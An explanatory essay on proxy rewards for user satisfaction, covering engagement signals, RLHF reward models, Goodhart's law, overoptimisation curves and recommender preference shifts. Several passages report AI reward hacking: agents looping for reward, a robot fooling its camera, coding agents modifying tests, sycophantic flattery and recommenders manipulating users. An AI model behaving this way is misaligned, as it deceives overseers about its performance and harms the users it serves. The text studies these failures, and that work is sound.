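# Proxy rewards for user satisfaction, and the alternatives to maximising them

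## What is a proxy for user satisfaction, and how does it steer an AI system?

A proxy for user satisfaction is a measurable quantity, such as clicks, minutes watched or thumbs-up ratings, that a company uses because it cannot measure whether a product did its user any good. Two large families of AI systems depend on such proxies. Recommender systems, such as those behind the feeds of YouTube, Instagram and X, choose which videos, posts or goods a person sees. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write replies, and their developers train them partly on people's judgments of which replies are better.

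Platforms use behaviour as a proxy because satisfaction is a state of mind that can change after the fact, and no company can ask every user about every item. They can record behaviour at almost no cost. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube puts the volume at more than 80 billion pieces of information a day. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, call such engagement signals "only a crude proxy for user utility" and note that platforms rarely collect data on utility itself. Their mathematical model shows that ranking by engagement can substantially reduce users' utility.

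### The signals, and where each can mislead

YouTube relied on clicks until 2011, when its engineers saw that a click does not mean someone watched the video. In the company's example, a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks a promising thumbnail and finds a stranger in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another video and finds the same thing. Each disappointing video still adds a click to the record. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) similarly criticises most recommenders for logging clicks as successes even when people make them in doubt or soon regret them.

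In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system, and views immediately fell by 20%. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports two explanations for the switch: watch time was better evidence that a video delivered what its title promised, and it converted directly into advertising. According to the paper, research has not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do. YouTube acknowledges that watch time is flawed, because a person can stay up late watching random videos and later wish they had spent the time learning a language.

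So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues from earlier studies that surveys come closer to what people feel than behaviour does, but few people answer them. YouTube therefore trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest, so the prediction is a proxy for a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for satisfaction. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, one of which gave a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Participants had also often found that wording matters, with large differences between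 asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Even a sincere answer can be a poor guide to benefit, and YouTube gives the example of a viewer who reports great satisfaction with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites research that uses the probability that a user will return as a behavioural proxy for long-term satisfaction. The hope is that people will not keep returning to a feed that merely tempts them. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends use the same platform.

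In chat assistants, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record a user's verdict on a single reply. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a flattering update of its GPT-4o model. Developers also show people two replies side by side and ask which is better. Raters then don't have to invent a scale, but a longer reply can win on length alone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, lists this length bias among the method's known difficulties.

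### What people do, what they say, and what is good for them

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from a person's choices, from *stated preferences*, which the person reports when asked. Clicks, watch time and return visits are evidence of the first kind, and survey answers are evidence of the second. A thumbs-up falls between the two because it is both an action and an opinion. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that people's choices are not fully rational and are limited to the options in front of them, and that people may misreport what they want when asked.

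The two kinds can give conflicting results for the same feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so on politics users' revealed preferences conflicted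 with their stated ones.

Stated preferences are not simply the honest ones. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by the survey answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of attacks on the other side stayed roughly the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might do better.

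Welfare, meaning how well things go for the person, is a third standard. The question of whether a recommender should serve what users choose or what makes them better off comes from welfare economics, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026). Someone may enjoy a film and wish they did not. Ashton and Franklin call this a guilty pleasure and treat it as evidence of a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. The flat-Earth viewer is a harder case. They watch the video to the end and give it five stars, so their behaviour and testimony agree, but it is still doubtful that the video did them any good. Before judging whether a proxy is good, a designer has to decide which of these standards it stands in for.

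The *proxy reward*, r, is the measurable score that a system's makers train or steer it to increase. The *true value*, v, is how good the outcome is for the user, judged by the standard that r stands in for. Companies can measure r from data on their servers, but usually nobody observes v.

### How a score turns into behaviour

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its actions, often by assigning a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, training makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the thermostat heats the room only when it is cold. Formally, the aim is to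 find a policy π that maximises the expected reward E[r]. A system that always takes the action with the highest expected reward is a *maximiser*.

The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, and a comfortable temperature is very nearly what its owner wants. A good answer to a question about somebody's marriage has no thermometer. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, on human judgments, so that it can take any question and reply and return one number predicting how highly people would rate that reply. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other:

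P(rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, without taking into account why the raters made them.

### Ranking a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow the steps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe four stages in the 2025 version. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores each by how the user will probably engage with it, filters out posts that are stale, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. The scoring stage is where the proxy enters. X (2026), in the description that accompanies a newer release, lists fifteen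 actions whose probabilities a model predicts for each post, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering and blocking the author, and combines them in one sum:

final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score and takes the top of the list. This does not require reinforcement learning, but the system still behaves much like a maximiser when choosing among the day's candidate posts.

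*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each action is worth. In 2023 X valued a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5, and the weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. If only replies and likes count, a clear explainer with a 1% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like scores 13.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.235 under the 2023 weights. A provocative post with a 6% chance of a reply and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.82. With a reply at 5.0 and a like still at 0.5, the provocative post leads by 0.31 to 0.15.

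Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful engagement, because a reply takes reading and writing. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that a user might also reply to an item out of anger. Each description fits some replies, but the sum gives them all the same weight. The negative weights help only when users give negative feedback, and a 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

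Outsiders can check only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen points at which X's public code depends on models, lists or settings that the release leaves out, and the components that decide ranking are among the hardest to inspect. What a platform "maximises" also depends on which of its goals is meant. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels: the company's overall goals, such as daily users or revenue; a team's targets over six to twelve months; the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing; and the terms in the ranking formula. A company may sincerely pursue long-term satisfaction as an overall goal, as YouTube says it does on its current help page, while its ranking formula adds up predicted clicks.

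### Training an assistant

A language model first learns, in *pre-training*, to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. A model in the same family that had received further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

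That further training starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. *Preference training* follows. The model writes several replies to a question, a reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this sequence in 2022, using roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 are longer. Many add rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and some train several specialist models and distil them into one. Preference training is still the stage that shapes tone and manner, which no program can check. Lambert calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

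OpenAI similarly describes using a mixture of reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. Choosing these weights is the same kind of decision as X's choice to give a reply a weight of 13.5, but it has a larger consequence because training can push an assistant to write whatever wording scores best, whereas a recommender can only pick among existing posts. The two kinds of system are also converging. X now ranks posts with a model based on its own language model, Grok, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with its recommenders.

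### Five replies to one question

The following example uses invented numbers to show the gap between r and v. A user asks an assistant whether to quit a stable job to pursue a weak business plan. The assistant has five possible replies. Its *base policy*, which is its behaviour before anyone optimises it for a higher score, gives each reply a probability. The proxy reward r is the share of users who would give the reply a thumbs-up. The true value v is how much the reply helps the user, with negative numbers for harm.

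| Reply | Base probability | Thumbs-up rate, r | True value, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank advice | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B: evasive answer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C: warm, with warnings | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D: mild flattery | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| E: extravagant flattery | 0.01 | 0.95 | −1.00 |

To find what the base policy earns on average, multiply each reply's score by its probability and add up:

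- average r = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.5215
- average v = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.20 + 0.01 × (−1.00) = 0.468

The thumbs-up rate correctly ranks frank advice and warm warnings above evasion, and a developer who used it only to discourage reply B would help users. The measure fails at the top of the scale. Under the base policy, reply E appears once in a hundred conversations and lowers average true value by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice. A maximiser gives reply E every time, because it has the largest r in the table, 0.95. The thumbs-up rate then rises from about 52% to 95%, which would look like a success on a company's dashboard, but the true value falls from 0.468 to −1. This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its worth once people aim at it.

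## Why does pushing a proxy higher eventually make things worse?

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later rewording about measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. A developer can't tell from the maxim how far to push a thumbs-up rate, because that depends on how the measure fails. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

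### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a video's average rating equals its true value plus some luck. The videos at the top of the ranking are partly good and partly lucky, so their true value tends to be a little lower than their ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this gap when value and luck both follow a bell curve. The real share of a video's lead is, on average, the variance of value divided by the combined variance of value and luck. If the two vary equally, a video rated two points above average is on average one point better. Choosing by rating therefore yields less value than the ratings suggest, but a higher rating still means a better video on average.

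That reassurance depends on the bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A system that picks the highest-scoring options then mostly picks ones whose scores are high because of error.

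*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and his co-authors saw this in other experiments with the same set-up, where optimised models wrote very long answers when users would have preferred a short one.

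In the *causal* variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. People who like an app open it often, but sending more notifications to increase visits does not make anyone like the app more.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims that learns what the proxy rewards. The maker of the misleading Wimbledon thumbnail is one example, and a language model that learns to deceive the users who rate it would be another. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not apply to stronger ones.

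### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects several well-known cases. In a racing game, a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A robot meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. This second case is close to rewarding user satisfaction because the robot learned from human feedback, and people approved of what looked like a grasp.

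Language models now behave in similar ways in similar games. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid-based safety tests into text and gave them to four models. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto an arrow tile, collecting the reward and stepping back, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

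The boat race is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and also earned more observed reward (24.1 against 9.4), so looping was a poor strategy even by the proxy's measure. The prompts also left out the aim of the game, and telling another model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. The gap between observed and hidden reward is clearer in a game about watering tomatoes, where GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 in observed reward and only 3.4 in hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao interpret this as exploiting the observations on which the reward depends. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened.

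Coding agents do this outside games. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of agents improving their benchmark scores by modifying the tests meant to check their code.

### Turning up the pressure on five replies

These cases show the result of optimisation, but not how it got there. The five replies to the user with the weak business plan show the process. The simplest way to optimise a proxy is *best-of-n* selection, in which the system draws n replies from the base policy, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest r. The underlying model stays the same, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

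The kept reply scores no higher than C only if all n draws are B, A or C, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It scores no higher than A with probability 0.7ⁿ. So the chance of keeping C is 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ, which for two draws is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. The same subtraction gives the other columns.

| n | B: evasive | A: frank | C: warm, with warnings | D: mild flattery | E: extravagant flattery | Average r | Average v |
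|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 0.522 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 16% | 33% | 32% | 17% | 2% | 0.625 | 0.534 |
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 42% | 30% | 4% | 0.709 | 0.489 |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 67% | 15% | 0.803 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0.895 | −0.561 |

With two draws, the evasive answer is selected only if both draws produce it, so its share falls from 40% to 16%. Of the 24 percentage points it loses, 15 go to the two good replies, eight to mild flattery and one to extravagant flattery. Users gain because the selection mostly discards a bad answer.

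At n = 4, selection has already removed nearly all evasive replies. Increasing n further therefore lowers the probability of frank advice, which earns fewer thumbs-up than flattery, and later of the warm reply too. Extravagant flattery is the rarest reply, but it is selected whenever it appears, and the chance that at least one of n draws contains it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 15% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

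*Overoptimisation* means raising the proxy past the point where true value starts to fall, which here is n = 2. The average thumbs-up rate rises at every step, so a developer can't tell from that rate alone when they have passed this point. The rise from 0.80 to 0.90 looks like the same kind of improvement as the earlier rise from 0.52 to 0.63.

### Measured curves

Nobody knows the true values of a real assistant's replies, and asking people to rate enough replies to trace the curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true values. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimised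 language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the optimised policy from the initial one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 for two draws, 6 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the initial policy's gold score to zero, they fitted two curves to the gold score R:

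- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation drags it down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. In reinforcement learning, the drag grows only with the logarithm of d, and both the climb and the decline take more KL divergence than in best-of-n, so the researchers advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation across methods.

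Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Bigger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model as the policy did not move the peak. The team attributes the lost slope at the start mainly to regressional Goodhart and the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise can't make the gold score go down.

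The experiment used GPT-3 models. Its main limitation, which still matters, is that it measures the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people, or between what raters choose and what is good for them. In the five-reply example, the raters themselves prefer flattery. A gold model trained on their choices would also score flattery higher, so its score would keep rising while users were being harmed.

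Other researchers have since found the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The paper also measures how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. This held when noise changed a third of the preference labels. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted badly.

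They also prove a ceiling. If the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Even in the most generous case, p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's side of the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

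The theorem explains the climb and the levelling off, but not the fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and maximising such an estimate never makes things worse on average. Actual reward models have systematic errors, which cause the fall. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, and they leave training a policy and using human preferences to future work.

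### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

Those curves describe particular proxies, but Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy could be built that never misleads. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no change that raises it can lower the true total. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. An omission is harmless as long as the things left out matter less in total than any single thing left in.

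Even this margin disappears once policies can involve chance. Suppose three replies are bad, fair and good, with proxy scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and true values of 0, 0.9 and 1. The proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that always gives the fair reply scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.9. A policy that gives the good reply 60% of the time and the bad one otherwise gets 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score but loses the user a third of the true value. To rule this out, the spacing of the scores has to match as well as their order. The general theorem is that, over all policies with free choice of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. For a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike,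 there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. Language models choose their words by probability, so the theorem for unrestricted policies is the relevant one.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any harmful step exists, however unlikely training is to take it, and it includes cases where the system might find a very good outcome that the proxy ignores. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. Under this definition, a reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic example, the base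 policy is ordinary human driving.

The thumbs-up rate for the five replies counts as a reasonable proxy because its correlation with v under the base policy is 0.44. At n = 4, average v is past its peak but still above the base policy's 0.468, so the system is overoptimised but not reward hacking in this sense. By n = 16, average v has fallen below the base policy's, so the system is also reward hacking. Comparing average v with the base policy's is the more useful test for a company deciding whether to ship a model, although someone still has to measure v.

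### What the proxy leaves out

The cleaning robot's neglected rooms get no dirtier, but in many real systems, attention or effort spent on what the proxy counts is taken from something it doesn't count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

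In an invented example, the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four stand at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until its two quantities reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, and by then the total has fallen to 14.1, less than at the start. The early gains are large because revenue and engagement quality were scarce, but each further unit of them takes more away from diversity and well-being.

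The damage in this example is limited because the quantities can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers quantities that can fall much further. If returns diminish in this way and at least one omitted quantity can drop low enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. The result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm or on which quantities the designers include.

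This eventual harm depends on the proxy staying fixed and on the system getting close to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy built from the quantities people currently care about most will improve matters for a while, provided the system wastes nothing. People can then replace the proxy before the improvement runs out, as long as the system does not change the world faster than they can react. Recommender companies do revise their formulas, as X did when it cut the weight of a reply. But their revisions may not account for the omitted quantities, since a company can hardly correct for a loss of community well-being that it cannot measure.

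### How much information would a safe proxy need?

A sufficiently detailed proxy might also avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues try to work out how much detail it would need. In their setup, a designer specifies a proxy once, and a system with an exact model of how the world works then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They consider only proxies that score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

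They define a catastrophe as an average value below some threshold between two baselines. The first is the best average value a policy can achieve when it is chosen without knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. This is roughly the status quo. The second is the average value when a very capable system maximises a goal unrelated to what anyone wants. They expect this to be close to zero, because such a system would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target.

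The theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must carry about the true reward to keep a perfect maximiser above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome turns out to be reachable. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one that lands heads with probability ε, which is slightly above the arbitrary-goal baseline. The 1/p appears because the proxy works like a ranked list of outcomes, and the system goes down the list until it finds one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer needs about a million good entries at the top.

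The number of bits the proxy needs depends heavily on the assumptions. To take invented numbers, a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.001 make D about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No preference dataset comes near that, because a comparison between two replies supplies at most one bit. But half a gigabyte is little data to store, and ordinary text also carries information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for a coding agent, up to billions of terabytes, by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. But their formula uses the number of bits needed to single out *some* safe outcome, which is close to the length of a full description only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

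The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is false in practice, which is why reward models are useful. A model that has learned that people dislike one insult can predict that they will dislike the next. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes fall into groups of equal value. The researchers argue that p stays tiny even then, on the assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. That is plausible for near-identical outcomes, but much less so for a broad group such as "the user gets an accurate answer", since some version of that is nearly always possible. If p is close to 1, the 4 billion bits in the example shrink to 4. The result therefore depends on how coarsely human values group outcomes, which nobody knows.

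The theorem's definition of "catastrophe" can also include small losses. The designer may set the threshold as high as the status quo, in which case an assistant that leaves people very slightly worse off than no assistant counts as catastrophic. The information requirement is greatest at that threshold. If the threshold drops to 0.01, so that only nearly worthless futures count, D falls from 4 bits to about 0.02. Because the definition concerns averages, a system that usually does very well but occasionally ruins everything might not count as catastrophic.

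Giving a fixed proxy to a near-perfect maximiser is dangerous if good outcomes are rare and knowing some of them helps little in identifying the rest. Current assistants are not near-perfect maximisers. Developers stop training them early and then freeze them, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when a frozen system is safe.

Their paper also has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, about a system that trades off proxy reward against distance from the ignorant baseline policies, a form of the KL regularisation discussed later. If the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some amount of pressure, will beat the status quo. The reason is the same as for the early rise in the five-reply table. When a proxy correlates positively with true value under the base policy,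 a slight shift towards higher scores raises true value, because replies on which the two disagree are still rare. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist. The gain may be tiny, and a designer who already has a proxy but cannot observe v cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop.

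## Do recommender systems change what users want and believe?

In the five-reply example, each reply keeps the same true value however often the assistant gives it. But a feed can change the tastes and opinions of people who spend an hour a day with it, and those changes affect what they click on later. A *preference shift* is a change in a person's tastes or opinions caused by the system serving them. If some tastes lead to more clicks than others, a system can raise its clicks by changing users' tastes as well as by choosing better posts.

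### When steering pays

Suppose a user's present tastes earn a recommender 0.6 clicks a session. The recommender could instead show material of another kind, which earns only 0.4 clicks a session at first. After three sessions the user has acquired a taste for it, and from then on it earns 0.9. Over T sessions, where T is at least three, the totals are:

- serving present tastes: 0.6T
- steering: 3 × 0.4 + 0.9(T − 3) = 0.9T − 1.5

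After five sessions, steering and not steering have each produced 3.0 clicks. After ten, steering has produced 7.5, compared with 6.0 without it. A system that maximises only the next session's clicks never steers, because steering would produce 0.4 clicks in that session instead of 0.6.

Reinforcement learning often has no fixed end date, so designers make later clicks count for less by multiplying the reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each session that passes. The first three sessions then carry a share 1 − γ³ of the total weight, and all later sessions carry γ³. Steering earns more discounted reward when 0.4(1 − γ³) + 0.9γ³ is more than 0.6, which happens when γ is above about 0.74.

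The example depends on recommendations changing tastes predictably, and on some tastes leading to more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why engagement might differ between tastes. A platform may have more content to suit some of them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with weak ones. The system also has to credit an early recommendation with clicks that come later, as reinforcement learning does. It needs only data in which certain sequences of recommendations end in more clicks, and doesn't need any concept of a taste.

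Click counts would not show that a user's preferences had changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still perform well by the usual measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

### Russell's predictable user

The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds that social media algorithms already do something like this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people "to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", and that this may be contributing to polarisation.

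A recommender can get more clicks from a more predictable user because it chooses what to show. Suppose one reader clicks on half of all political articles and half of all sports articles, and another clicks on 90% of the political ones and 10% of the sports ones. Given an even mix, they click equally often. But a recommender that shows the second reader only politics gets 0.9 clicks per article on average, while no selection gets more than 0.5 from the first. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, which would mean a recommender can get more clicks from them.

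Russell offers little evidence that this is happening. His source for the manipulation claim is a *Wired* article he co-wrote. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage from the book and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so the gain from making them more predictable would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving them information. For example, a person who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches its later videos may have wanted such videos all along.

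In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the danger more cautiously, as the possibility that a machine gradually moulds people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He notes that culture and propaganda have long done the same. It would also be bad if preferences never changed, since newborns have almost none of the preferences they will hold as adults. This makes true value harder to define. A designer has to decide whether v should reflect what the user wanted in 2022 or what they will want in 2035, and a system that steers preferences can influence what they will want.

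### Experiments on simulated users

Deliberately manipulating real users would be unethical, and no dataset records what people truly prefer, so researchers have used simulated users to test recommenders' incentive to manipulate. The most detailed demonstration is *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), which starts from a causal argument.

A recommender has a record of past clicks but not of the interests behind them. In one paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice's interest makes her more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Reading can also change a person's interests, so a recommendation can raise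 later reward by changing the reader. Training on long-run reward doesn't distinguish clicks gained this way from clicks gained by finding suitable articles, as intended.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender system exploiting its influence over users. They distinguish whether a system could learn to do this from whether a given system has. One would test the second by training the same system in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' interests. If the two versions would recommend different things in any situation, the original system is tampering with users.

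In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 for each click. Every user has a probability of clicking on each source, but the recommender's only inputs are how often it has shown each one and how often the user clicked. A "strong left" user starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The other four user types are moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right.

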